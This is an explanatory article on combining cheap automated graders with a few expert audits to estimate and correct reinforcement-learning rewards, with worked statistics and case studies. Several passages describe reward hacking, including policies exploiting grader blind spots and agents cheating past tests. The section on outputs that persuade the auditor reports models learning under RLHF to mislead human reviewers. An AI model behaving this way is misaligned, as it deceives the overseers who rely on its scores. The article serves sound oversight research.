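# Correcting cheap automated rewards with a small number of expert audits

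## What expert audits can correct in a cheap reward signal

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. A language model gets a task and writes an output, a grader gives that output a numerical score (the reward), and an optimiser adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model in training the *policy*. For any given task, the policy defines a probability distribution over possible outputs, and training changes that distribution.

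Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the goal as a one-line maximisation. Leaving aside a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest average reward,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

where $x$ is a task, $y$ is an output that the policy produces for it, and $r$ is the score. Quality enters this formula only through $r$. Where $r$ is wrong, the optimiser pushes just as hard.

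And $r$ has to be cheap, because the grader must score every output that the policy produces in training. For code, the grader is usually a suite of tests. For prose it may be a second language model acting as judge, or a reward model, which is a network that developers have trained to predict human preferences. All of these are *cheap graders*, also known as proxies, since their score stands in for something else that the developer actually wants. An *expert audit* is a thorough, costly review of a single output by a person or system that the developer trusts far more than the grader. The verdict of an audit is a *gold label*, and for statistical purposes it counts as the truth. (Experts make mistakes too, so getting labels that deserve this treatment takes some work.)

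Automated grades can differ greatly from expert judgments. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real problems in open-source software and grades each fix with automated tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects reviewed fixes that had passed the tests and decided whether they would accept them. They didn't know whether a human or an AI had written each fix. To allow for noise in the reviewing, METR scaled the results against the verdicts on the benchmark's own reference fixes. The maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automated score, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, and many of the rejections were for basic functional errors. Four reviewers are too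 few to establish the exact figure, but a gap that large is hard to attribute to taste.

Graders can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes tests that were written to check one specific change and can therefore reject valid solutions that take a different approach.

### Bias and variance in a constructed example

In a hypothetical example, a coding agent has made 10,000 attempts at programming tasks. A test suite has graded them all and passed 70%, but nobody has audited them. The developer then draws another 200 attempts at random from the same policy, runs the same tests on them, and pays experts to audit every one.

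| | Expert passes | Expert fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes** | 110 | 30 | 140 |
| **Grader fails** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **Total** | 120 | 80 | 200 |

The grader passes 140 of the 200 attempts, or 70%, in line with the larger batch. The experts pass 120, or 60%, so the grader's pass rate is 10 points too high. The grader passes 30 bad attempts, which adds 15 points, and fails 10 good ones, which subtracts 5.

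The *bias* of a grader is the average difference between its score and the gold label on a stated set of outputs. In the example it is $(30-10)/200 = 0.10$ for the code this policy currently writes for these tasks. The same test suite could have a quite different bias on a policy that wrote different code.

*Variance* measures how much an estimate would change if the developer repeated the sampling. It is usually expressed as the standard error, roughly the typical size of the sampling mistake, which for a pass rate $p$ on $n$ attempts is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. This is about half a point for the 10,000 grades and about 3.5 points for the 200 expert verdicts. More data of the same kind reduces variance but not bias, so a million grades from this test suite would give a very precise 70% while the true rate would still be somewhere near 60%. Methods such as prediction-powered inference average the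 automated scores and add a correction from the audited few, and they aim to combine the low variance of the automated scores with the expert verdicts' lack of bias.

In general, the developer could not have found those 10 points by studying the training logs more closely instead of paying experts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by comparing two possible worlds, both with a pass/fail grader that never rejects a correct answer. In one world, every answer that passes is correct, while in the other, some are wrong. The grader returns identical scores in both, so training makes identical updates, and the whole record of the run, including outputs, scores and gradients, follows the same probability distribution. Any alarm built from that record will go off equally often in the two worlds. In the coding example, the 7,000 passes are compatible with any true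 success rate from zero to 70%. If the grader can also fail correct answers, they are compatible with any true success rate.

Auditing an output breaks the tie because it rules out every world in which that output has the opposite label. The proof covers someone who knows nothing about the task beyond the record. An engineer who reads the code and spots a trick is using outside knowledge of correctness, which amounts to a small audit.

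### Measuring the policy and teaching it

Expert audits can help measure how good the policy is, which requires a single number. They can also help change what the policy learns, which requires a score for each output. Audits can make the measurement perfect without improving what the policy learns.

To see why, suppose the developer takes the 10 points of bias and subtracts 0.10 from every score. A pass now earns 0.9 and a fail earns −0.1. The average over the 10,000 attempts is 0.60, which matches the experts' figure. Training resumes, and the policy learns exactly what it would have learned before. The optimiser follows the gradient

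$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\,],$$

and taking a constant $c$ off every reward changes this by $c\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)]$. That expectation equals the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. They always sum to one, so it is zero. In plain words, training responds to differences between scores, and subtracting the same amount from everything leaves the differences alone. The 30 bad attempts that slipped through still score a full point more than the 50 that failed.

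Scaled up to the unaudited batch, the audits imply that about 1,500 of the 7,000 passes are bad and about 500 of the 3,000 fails are good. But training needs the correct reward for each attempt, and these counts don't identify which attempts were misgraded. The two kinds of error can even cancel out. If each had turned up 20 times among the 200 audits, the average would need no correction, yet one attempt in five would still earn the wrong reward.

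If the policy is trained on the uncorrected reward, the measurement also goes out of date. Good and bad passes earn the same reward, so the policy can drift towards bad ones if they are easier to produce. Most graders have *blind spots*, kinds of output that they systematically score too high, and an optimiser is quite good at finding them. *Over-optimisation* is the stage of training at which the grader's score still rises while the gold score falls. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised model really has improved on the measure, but the measure was never quite the right one. In one extreme case, Moya and colleagues trained a small model on a digit-replacement task with a grader that checked only the last two digits. The grader eventually passed 99.4% of answers when only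 2.2% were correct, so subtracting 10 points would not have helped much.

Training a policy well can require a score that is wrong as a measurement. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a fail earns 0. When an audit catches an attempt that cheated its way past the tests, the accurate score is 0, but the method in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) gives it −1. If the only passes among several attempts at a problem are cheats, accurate scoring gives every attempt 0, and the policy learns nothing from that problem. With −1, the cheats score below the honest failures, and training pushes the policy away from them exactly as hard as the raw grader's scores would have pushed it towards them. If the developer scored the 30 bad passes in the table this way and then averaged, the policy's estimated success rate would be 40%, which is 20 points too low.

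The choice of what to audit can also depend on whether the audits are for measuring or teaching. Random audits suit measuring because, suitably reweighted, they give on average the same reward as auditing everything. For teaching, *Audit Where Hacks Pay* reports that auditing the problems with the fewest passes first suppressed cheating with half the labels, in three runs on LeetCode programming problems. That advantage may not be general, since random and targeted audits raised quality by about the same amount per audit in the experiments in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026).

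Those experiments also show that the two jobs can interfere with each other. The audits fed some of the gold score into training, so the gold score was no longer a neutral measure of the resulting models. One problem is reuse, since a policy will look good on the outputs that experts have corrected for it. A developer can avoid this by holding some audits back for measurement only, but holding back 100 of the 200 audits raises the standard error on the experts' pass rate from 3.5 points to about 4.9. Holding audits back doesn't solve the other problem, which is that a policy trained on expert verdicts moves towards whatever the experts approve, including their mistakes. Only a different judge would notice those mistakes.

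### Where the idea comes from

Statisticians worked out how to combine cheap and expensive measurements long before anyone trained a language model. In April 1937, at a conference in Washington, Milton Friedman and Sidney Wilcox asked the statistician Jerzy Neyman about a federal survey of family spending. Measuring spending took long, expensive interviews, while asking about income was cheap, and they needed to know how many families should get each. Neyman published his answer in 1938 and reprinted it in *Lectures and Conferences on Mathematical Statistics and Probability* (1952). He proposed asking a large random sample the cheap question, sorting the families into strata by their answers, then interviewing a few from each stratum. He called this double sampling, and survey statisticians now usually call it two-phase sampling. *Note on the double sampling method* (Kono, 1950) credits him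 with the first theory of the stratified version. In an example where an interview cost 40 times as much as the cheap question, spending the whole budget on interviews gave a variance 46% higher than double sampling did. Where an interview cost only four times as much, double sampling was nearly 6% worse. Neyman used the cheap answers only to sort families, never as a biased stand-in for their spending, so his method is more a precursor of the audit scheme than an early version of it. The idea of using a few expert judgments to train an agent came much later. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) suggested combining a few calls to the true objective with frequent calls to an imperfect proxy. One framework it proposed was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent sees its true reward on only a small fraction of episodes but has to do well on all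 of them, so it must learn which proxies predict that reward and under what conditions. As a first test, the paper proposed simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible on a random 10% of episodes.

### The order of work

A developer who wants both an estimate of the policy's true score and a corrected training signal has to start with the gold label, because its errors carry over into every later number. The next step is to estimate the true score, with a margin of error. The same audits show where the grader and the experts disagree, which helps the developer decide which outputs to audit with the rest of the budget. The developer can then use the expert verdicts to correct the training signal output by output, and retrain the grader on the audited outputs so that it makes fewer of the same mistakes. Training keeps changing the policy, so the old audits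 come to describe outputs it no longer produces. The developer therefore has to audit new outputs from the current policy and check the correction again.

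## Making audits reliable enough to serve as gold labels

Every method for correcting an automated grader compares its score with the gold label and attributes the whole difference to grader error. If tests rightly fail a bad attempt but an expert passes it, the correction treats the tests as too strict.

When work has no answer key, it isn't obvious what counts as an expert mistake. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, define the true label as the one that a stated review protocol would assign. A reviewer who hurries and assigns a different label has made a mistake. Because the protocol's label is correct by definition, the developer has to decide in advance what a proper review consists of.

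### What an audit has to include

An audit needs a written standard. For an early review of agents' code, METR (2025) listed five kinds of fault that could keep a change out of a project: missing or incorrect core functionality, inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting problems and other weaknesses in code quality. Specific criteria make it much easier for experts to agree. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts from the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work and agreed with each other 71% of the time. In *MKA* (2026), which also covers professional tasks, raters marked work against written pass/fail criteria and agreed on 99.8% of verdicts. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since agreeing on whether a budget includes travel costs is easier than agreeing on which of two budgets is better. Near-perfect agreement on the criteria also doesn't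 show that they cover everything that matters.

Reviewers can also change their standards as they go, a problem that *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) calls criteria drift. A developer can check for it by slipping a few early outputs back into the queue later.

The expert should record a score before seeing the grader's. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers label quotes from community conversations by theme, and showed some of them labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster, and people adopted them often enough to change the overall distribution of labels. When the researchers scored language models against those labels, the models looked significantly better. These were crowdworkers on a subjective task, and experts may be less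 easily influenced. But suppose the experts in the coding example had seen the test results and accepted 15 of the 30 bad passes. They would have passed 135 attempts instead of 120, and the grader's bias would have appeared to be 2.5 points instead of 10. The annotation project in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) avoided this by revealing the model's output only after annotators had made their initial judgments.

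When the task is long, the expert should examine the whole *trajectory*, the record of every command, edit and message leading to the final output. An agent might copy its fix from a later version of the project or delete a colleague's files, and the final code would look the same. The written standard has to state whether an attempt fails if the agent does these things. Such actions matter most when the verdict is used for training, because the optimiser reinforces the whole run, not just its last step.

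Finally, a second expert should audit a random subset without seeing the first expert's verdicts. Suppose the second expert takes 40 of the 200 attempts, each expert passes 24 of them, and they agree on 34, or 85%. Two people who each passed 60% at random would agree 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the experts covered,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.85 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.69,$$

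where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) proposes a stricter protocol for companies, with at least two blinded graders on every task and a third to settle disputes. A measure counts towards decisions only if kappa reaches 0.6. If it falls short, the company rewrites the scoring rubric and leaves the AI system alone.

### Random and systematic expert error

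Some expert errors cancel out. If the experts wrongly pass eight attempts and wrongly fail eight others, their pass rate is still 60%. These errors still make the estimate less precise, partly because an automated grader can't predict random mistakes, which limits how many audits it can save. Errors cancel only when there are equal numbers of mistakes in each direction. Equal error rates aren't enough, because experts who misjudged a random 10% of all attempts would wrongly fail 12 of the 120 good ones and wrongly pass 8 of the 80 bad ones, giving a pass rate of 58%.

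When experts consistently err in one direction, the correction carries their error into the result. Suppose experts pass 120 of 200 audited samples, but 10 of those passes are bad work. The experts' labels give a success rate of 60%, but the true rate is 110 out of 200, or 55%. If the pass rate on the automated tests is 70%, the developer subtracts 10 points instead of 15 and reports a corrected rate of 60%.

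More audits make this worse in one respect, because they make the developer more confident of a wrong number. With 200 audits, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 53% to 67%, which includes the true value. With 2,000, the interval narrows to about 58% to 62% and no longer includes the true value.

The effect on training depends on whether the tests also passed the ten attempts that the experts passed by mistake. If they did, nothing in the data marks those attempts as unusual, and the policy earns full reward for them. The ten could also be the only attempts that the experts passed and the tests failed. In that case the tests never rejected good work, and "correcting" them would teach the policy to write the bad code that the tests had caught.

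A second expert who misses the same bugs will agree with the first, so a high kappa is no protection. What helps is a slower and more trusted review of a random subset of the audits. Chew and Williams work out the statistics for this arrangement, in which ordinary reviewers label a sample and a senior adjudicator rechecks part of it. Each ordinary audit gets an adjusted label

$$\hat{M} = \hat{\mu} + \frac{V}{\rho}\,(A - \hat{\mu}),$$

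where $\hat{\mu}$ is a prediction of the adjudicator's verdict, $V$ is 1 if the adjudicator rechecked this audit and 0 if not, $\rho$ is the probability of a recheck, and $A$ is the adjudicator's verdict. For a simple version, let the prediction be the ordinary reviewer's own verdict. The adjudicator rechecks 40 of the 200 audits at random, so $\rho = 0.2$, and overturns two passes and no fails. Each overturned pass gets the label $1 + 5(0 - 1) = -4$, while the other 118 passes stay at 1. The labels add up to 110, which gives 55%. A label of −4 makes no sense as a verdict on one attempt, but the average comes out right because each reversal stands in for others that the adjudicator didn't look at. Two reversals are thin evidence, of course, and this correction has a standard error of about 3.4 points.

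The method works only if the developer sets the recheck probabilities and gives every audit some chance of being rechecked. If the adjudicator sees only the cases where two reviewers disagree, errors that both reviewers make go undetected. In simulations and on a set of Wikipedia comments, the method's typical error was 10–17% lower than with the adjudicated labels alone, as long as the ordinary reviewers' labels carried useful information. The method also assumes that the adjudicator is right.

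### Maintainers against test suites

In real reviews, experts both accept bad work and reject good work. To compare SWE-bench Verified scores with maintainers' decisions, METR collected 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) that five AI models had written for 95 tasks. Two of the maintainers came from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. METR counted changes that failed the automated tests as rejections without sending them for review. This seems reasonable, since in a small side check the tests wrongly rejected valid work on only 1 of 27 tasks.

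The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written reference fixes, although the projects had merged all of them. Dividing the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68 gives the gap of 24.2 points (standard error 2.7). Without that scaling, the gap is 34.9 points. The scaling corrects for the maintainers' strictness only if they reject sound agent code as often as sound human code, and nobody knows whether they do.

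There are other reasons to treat the figure as approximate. The scaled gap was about 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual checks, so METR told them that the changes had passed automated tests. An audit should withhold such hints, and if this one made the maintainers lenient, the real gap is larger. They also judged the finished code without the agents' trajectories. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and today's much stronger agents may have a different gap.

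Maintainers can be too lenient when reading the code doesn't reveal the fault. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) covers changes that coding agents wrote to make software faster. Of 30 such changes that maintainers had merged, 18 delivered the improvement when the researchers measured it, while 9 brought no significant gain or made things slower. Of 28 merged fixes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old, slow code, so those tests didn't verify the improvement. A merge decision is less thorough than a paid audit, but an auditor who only read the code would probably make the same mistake.

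### Agreement where judgment is hard

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measured how well experts and models judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers scored 135 model-written proposals, with four researchers on each. They scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure agreement, the study compared each researcher's preferences with those of the pair they hadn't talked to.

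Before discussion, researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement across all the revised judgments was 49%, so discussion alone didn't help. It reached 68% only for judgments that researchers made after discussion and with strong confidence. For proposals at least two points apart on the five-point scale, it reached 83%, but that figure is based on fewer than 20 pairs.

Baig and colleagues used these filters to build a benchmark of 92 pairs, on which they estimate that experts match the reference label 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, and the others did no better than chance. Filtering makes sense for a benchmark, but a developer who wants to know how good a policy is can't filter audits this way, because the policy also produces cases on which experts feel unsure. Dropping those cases would give a precise estimate for the easy outputs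 only.

In the recorded discussions, about a quarter of the disagreements came from someone misreading a proposal or not knowing the relevant earlier work, and a more careful audit could catch those. But 23% came from different expectations about what would work in practice, and 21% from weighing importance, novelty and tractability differently. More care won't settle these, so the developer has to choose whose view counts or write the weights into the standard.

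Low agreement among experts can also make an automated grader look better than it is. In *GDPval*, the automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement among the experts themselves. In *MKA*, the automated rater matched people on 96.2% of verdicts, against a human ceiling of 99.8%. The gap to the human ceiling is similar in both, but the *GDPval* grader disagrees with an expert on about a third of comparisons.

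### Outputs that persuade the auditor

The worst case is a policy that learns to look right to the people checking it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy on an automated imitation of human ratings. One task was writing short programs. Reviewers in a pilot had mostly checked programs with a couple of simple tests, so the training reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests. Ten students with Python experience then had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. The gold labels came from the benchmark's full test suites, which averaged 34 tests per problem.

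After training, the share of programs that reviewers approved rose by 14 percentage points, though the share that were correct barely rose. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, reviewers approved 29.6% of the wrong programs before training and 47.9% after. Less effort doesn't explain this, since they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The wrong programs had become harder to read and often passed every test that a reviewer thought of.

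In the coding example, 90 of the 200 attempts are actually bad, and the experts pass 10 of them. If training made bad attempts more convincing, so that experts passed them 18 percentage points more often, the experts would pass about 68% of all attempts instead of 60%. The developer would see an improvement of about eight points in the expert audits, even though the true rate had stayed at 55%.

Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for the study's other task, answering questions about long stories. The code had cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in 86–88% of cases, and the reward model never saw the story. The policy therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and training could reward little besides persuasive argument.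 When they reran one version with full stories and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They didn't repeat the human reviews or rerun the programming task, where the code had cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions. They still think the risk is plausible.

The size of the effect in Wen's study doesn't reliably predict its size in ordinary training. The danger is probably greatest when the policy can't succeed honestly, which is also when a developer most needs the audits. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) raises the same concern. It found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to over 80% and, on a shopping benchmark, made misleading language such as weasel words and unverified claims more frequent.

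### Tools, time and model-written critiques

The evidence is mixed on whether tools, freely chosen checks and online research make audits more reliable. Tools help most when they directly measure what the output promises, as when *Merged, Not Measured* timed the code. Letting reviewers choose their own checks helps less, as with Wen's reviewers, who could run any test they liked. Online research can even backfire. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) let people without specialist knowledge look things up while checking an AI system's answers, and they grew more confident in the answers, even wrong ones.

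Giving auditors more time probably reduces hurried misreadings. The gold labels for Wen's story questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, while single reviewers with three minutes misjudged over 40% of answers even before RLHF. Because the groups also had more people, the difference can't be attributed to time alone. The experts in *GDPval* spent over an hour on each comparison and still disagreed on more than a quarter of them.

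Critiques written by models can find many errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. He didn't count false alarms, which would take up an auditor's time.

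A critique also has to change the expert's mind if and only if it is right. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI judge's verdicts on teaching videos caught only 44% of the errors that the researchers had planted, with a 10% false-alarm rate, and rarely revised their own ratings. In a trial on a single paper in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four reviewers who shared one AI critique rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, where the original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only one paper, it's impossible to tell whether the critique informed the reviewers or merely anchored them. Recchia's team showed people the model's arguments for both possible answers. This gave no overall advantage, but it did improve accuracy on the questions that the model had got wrong, which are the ones audits are meant to catch.

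A sensible compromise is for the expert to score the output alone, read critiques from several models, and then record a second score with reasons for any change. The developer can use the second score as the gold label and keep the first to measure how much the critiques change the expert's scores.

### A weekly panel at Netflix

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix keeps checking cheap LLM judges against people. A language model writes short explanations of why the service is recommending a title, and the judges decide which ones are fit to show. In the company's experiments, the judges assessed hundreds of thousands of explanations a week. Netflix's writing experts wrote the guidelines, and human raters must give a reason when they fail an explanation.

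Each week the team draws about 300 explanations, taking some that the judges passed at once, some that they passed after revision and some that they rejected, with extra weight on new titles. At least three raters review each one, and the majority verdict becomes the reference label. The team then scores both the judge and each individual rater against that label. For every measure $M$, the judge has to satisfy

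$$M(\text{judge}) \ge \text{mean}(M(\text{raters})) - 2\,\text{sd}(M(\text{raters})),$$

where sd is the standard deviation across raters. One such measure is *specificity*, the share of bad explanations that the grader fails. If three raters scored 0.90, 0.84 and 0.78 on it, the mean would be 0.84 and the standard deviation 0.06, so the judge would need at least 0.72.

The bar for the judge drops in weeks when the material is hard and the raters disagree more, which is fair. But it would also drop if the raters became careless, and a standard deviation computed from three people is unreliable. If most of the panel makes the same error, that error becomes part of the reference label, and a judge that avoided it would be marked down. A developer who adopted this scheme would still want an adjudicator to recheck some of the majority verdicts.

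If the judge falls below the bar, the team retunes it and a person reviews the new version before it goes live. This never happened during a five-week test on tens of millions of members, but raters reading the weekly samples kept finding problems that didn't show up in the agreement figures. For example, some explanations likened two stand-up specials that shared superficial tags but came from very different cultural contexts. When a problem like this recurs, the experts revise the guidelines and the team retunes the judges to match. Labels from before a revision follow the old standard, so anyone pooling them with newer ones should relabel them first.

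## Estimating a policy's true score from many cheap grades and a few audits

The developer in the coding example wants to combine the test suite's estimate of 70%, which is precise but biased, with the experts' estimate of 60%, which is unbiased but noisier. The calculations below treat the experts' verdicts as correct.

### The difference estimator

Write $Y$ for the gold label of an attempt and $F$ for its cheap score, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The developer wants the policy's true success rate, $\mathbb{E}[Y]$. For any grader, however bad,

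$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = \mathbb{E}[F] + \mathbb{E}[Y - F].$$

The average cheap score $\mathbb{E}[F]$ needs no experts, so the developer can estimate it from all $N = 10{,}000$ unaudited attempts. The average correction $\mathbb{E}[Y-F]$ needs both verdicts on the same attempt, so it has to come from the $n = 200$ audits. Putting sample averages in place of the expectations gives the *difference estimator*:

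$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{unaudited}} F_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audited}} (Y_i - F_i).$$

In the example, $Y - F$ is −1 for the 30 bad attempts that the tests passed, +1 for the 10 good ones that they failed, and zero for the other 160. The correction averages −0.10, so the estimate is $0.70 - 0.10 = 0.60$.

This estimate matches the experts' own pass rate only because the tests passed exactly 70% of both sets. If they had passed 73% of the 10,000 attempts, the 200 audited attempts would look like a slightly weak sample of the policy's work, and the difference estimator would give 63% instead of 60%.

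The grader's bias cancels in expectation. The unaudited average has expectation $\mathbb{E}[F]$ and the correction has expectation $\mathbb{E}[Y] - \mathbb{E}[F]$, so their sum has expectation $\mathbb{E}[Y]$ whatever $\mathbb{E}[F]$ is. A useless grader that passed every attempt would give $1.00 + (0.60 - 1.00) = 0.60$, which is the experts' pass rate.

The cancellation requires $\mathbb{E}[F]$ to be the same for the audited and unaudited attempts. This holds when the developer draws both sets at random from the same policy on the same mix of tasks. If the audits come from an earlier policy, or the experts chose attempts that looked suspicious, the grader may have a different bias on each set. With a bias of 25 points on the unaudited attempts and 10 on the audited ones, the estimate would be 15 points too high, and the developer could not detect the error from the formula.

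The two averages come from different attempts, so their variances add:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\text{Var}(F)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(Y-F)}{n}.$$

With 10,000 cheap grades, the unaudited part adds almost nothing to the standard error. The audited part's contribution depends on how much the correction varies from attempt to attempt. The correction is zero whenever the tests and the experts agree, so it varies less than the verdict itself. Here $\text{Var}(Y-F)$ is 0.19 and $\text{Var}(Y)$ is 0.24. The standard error falls from 3.5 points to 3.1, which would take about 247 audits without the cheap grades.

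### How heavily to weight the grader

Now suppose the developer had a worse grader. It also passes 140 of the 200 audited attempts, but only 90 of those are good, and 30 of the 60 it fails are good too. Its bias is the same 10 points, and the difference estimator still removes it. But the correction is now non-zero on 80 attempts instead of 40, which raises the standard error to 4.4 points, so the developer would get a more precise estimate from the audits alone.

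The remedy is to use the cheap scores at reduced strength. The same estimator with a weight $\lambda$ is

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar{Y}_{\text{audited}} + \lambda\,(\bar{F}_{\text{unaudited}} - \bar{F}_{\text{audited}}),$$

where the bars are averages. The bracket shows whether the audited attempts scored better or worse than the rest, and $\lambda$ sets how far the developer adjusts the experts' average in response. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the audits alone, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the difference estimator. The bracket is zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any $\lambda$ fixed in advance. Statisticians call $F$ a *control variate* when they use it this way: a cheap quantity, correlated with the one they want, that reduces the noise of an estimate without biasing it.

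The variance is a quadratic in $\lambda$,

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\Big[\text{Var}(Y) - 2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(Y,F) + \lambda^2\Big(1+\frac{n}{N}\Big)\text{Var}(F)\Big],$$

where the covariance $\text{Cov}(Y,F)$ measures how far the two verdicts move together. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight and the smallest variance:

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(Y,F)}{(1+n/N)\,\text{Var}(F)}, \qquad \text{Var}(\hat\theta_{\lambda^*}) = \frac{\text{Var}(Y)}{n}\Big(1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\Big).$$

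Here $\rho$ is the correlation between grader and expert, which is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. In the example the covariance is $0.55 - 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.13$, so $\lambda^*$ is $0.13/(1.02 \times 0.21) \approx 0.61$ and $\rho$ is 0.58. The standard error falls to 2.8 points, as if the developer had run 298 audits instead of 200.

The table gives standard errors in percentage points for both graders. The numbers in brackets are the number of audits needed to reach the same precision without a grader.

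| | Test suite ($\rho = 0.58$) | Worse grader ($\rho = 0.13$) |
|---|---|---|
| **Audits alone** | 3.5 (200) | 3.5 (200) |
| **Difference estimator, $\lambda = 1$** | 3.1 (247) | 4.4 (122) |
| **Best $\lambda$** | 2.8 (298) | 3.4 (204) |

The variance formula doesn't include the grader's bias, so for this purpose a grader that scores attempts 30 points too high but mostly separates good ones from bad ones is more useful than an unbiased grader that makes its mistakes at random. Because the formula squares $\rho$, even a grader whose scores tend to fall as the experts' scores rise would help, with a negative $\lambda$.

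For a pass/fail grader, the best weight $\lambda$ is close to the gap between the experts' pass rates on attempts the grader passed and attempts it failed. Experts passed 110 of the 140 attempts that passed the tests (79%) and 10 of the 60 that failed them (17%), a gap of 62 points, so each extra point on the tests' pass rate predicts about 0.62 of a point on the true rate. The best $\lambda$ is slightly smaller than this gap because 10,000 grades still contain a little noise. If the tests had passed 73% of the large batch, the estimate would be about 61.8%, compared with 63% from the plain difference estimator. Neyman's double sampling, with the tests' passes and fails as its strata, gives nearly the same estimate.

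The choice of $\lambda$ doesn't have to be exact. In the example, any value between 0.4 and 0.8 keeps the standard error at or below about 2.9 points. Collecting more cheap grades soon adds little precision. With 200 unaudited attempts, the 200 audits give an estimate as precise as 240 audits would alone. That figure rises to 278 with 1,000 unaudited attempts, 298 with 10,000, and 301 with an unlimited number. Further improvement requires more audits or a grader that agrees more closely with the experts.

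### Why noisy experts limit the saving

Several years before this method became popular, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) used it in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* to evaluate predecessors of today's language models. These systems summarised news articles or answered questions. The cheap grades came from automatic metrics such as ROUGE, which counts how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. The audits were about 10,000 judgments by paid crowdworkers.

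Crowdworkers disagree, and the paper's formula separates their disagreement from real differences in quality. Let $\sigma_f^2$ be the variance between outputs in the verdict that people would give on average, and $\sigma_a^2$ the variance between people judging the same output. The grader can't predict the disagreement, so with unlimited cheap scores the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\big[\sigma_f^2(1-\rho^2) + \sigma_a^2\big],$$

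where $\rho$ is now the correlation between the grader and the average human verdict. Without the grader it is $(\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_a^2)/n$. Dividing one by the other, and writing $\gamma = \sigma_a^2/\sigma_f^2$, gives the *data efficiency*, the factor by which the grader multiplies the value of each human judgment:

$$\text{DE} = \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\rho^2+\gamma}.$$

A perfect metric, with $\rho = 1$, reaches only $(1+\gamma)/\gamma$. For most of the questions that crowdworkers answered, $\gamma$ was close to 1, so a perfect metric could at most have halved the number of judgments needed. Chaganty and colleagues also proved that no unbiased estimator that uses only the human judgments and the metric's scores has a lower worst-case variance than theirs, so a different formula wouldn't remove this limit.

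We can estimate the cap from the double review in the coding example. If experts are interchangeable and judge independently, the correlation between two experts' verdicts on the same attempt is $1/(1+\gamma)$. For pass/fail verdicts with equal pass rates, this correlation equals Cohen's kappa, which was 0.69. This gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.45 and a cap of 3.2, so even with a grader that perfectly predicted the average expert's verdict, 200 audits would give an estimate no more precise than about 640 audits alone. The example's correlation of 0.58 needs no further adjustment for noise because it was measured against single, noisy verdicts.

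The actual reduction in human judgments was much smaller than the cap. Data efficiency ranged from 1.08 to 1.15, which means 7–13% fewer judgments were needed. This was largely because the metrics were inaccurate. On the question-answering task, 56% of the distinct answers were correct but scored below 0.5 on ROUGE, often because they used different words from the reference. Chaganty and colleagues estimated that noiseless human judgments would have raised data efficiency to about 1.5, and that a perfect metric would have raised it to about 3.

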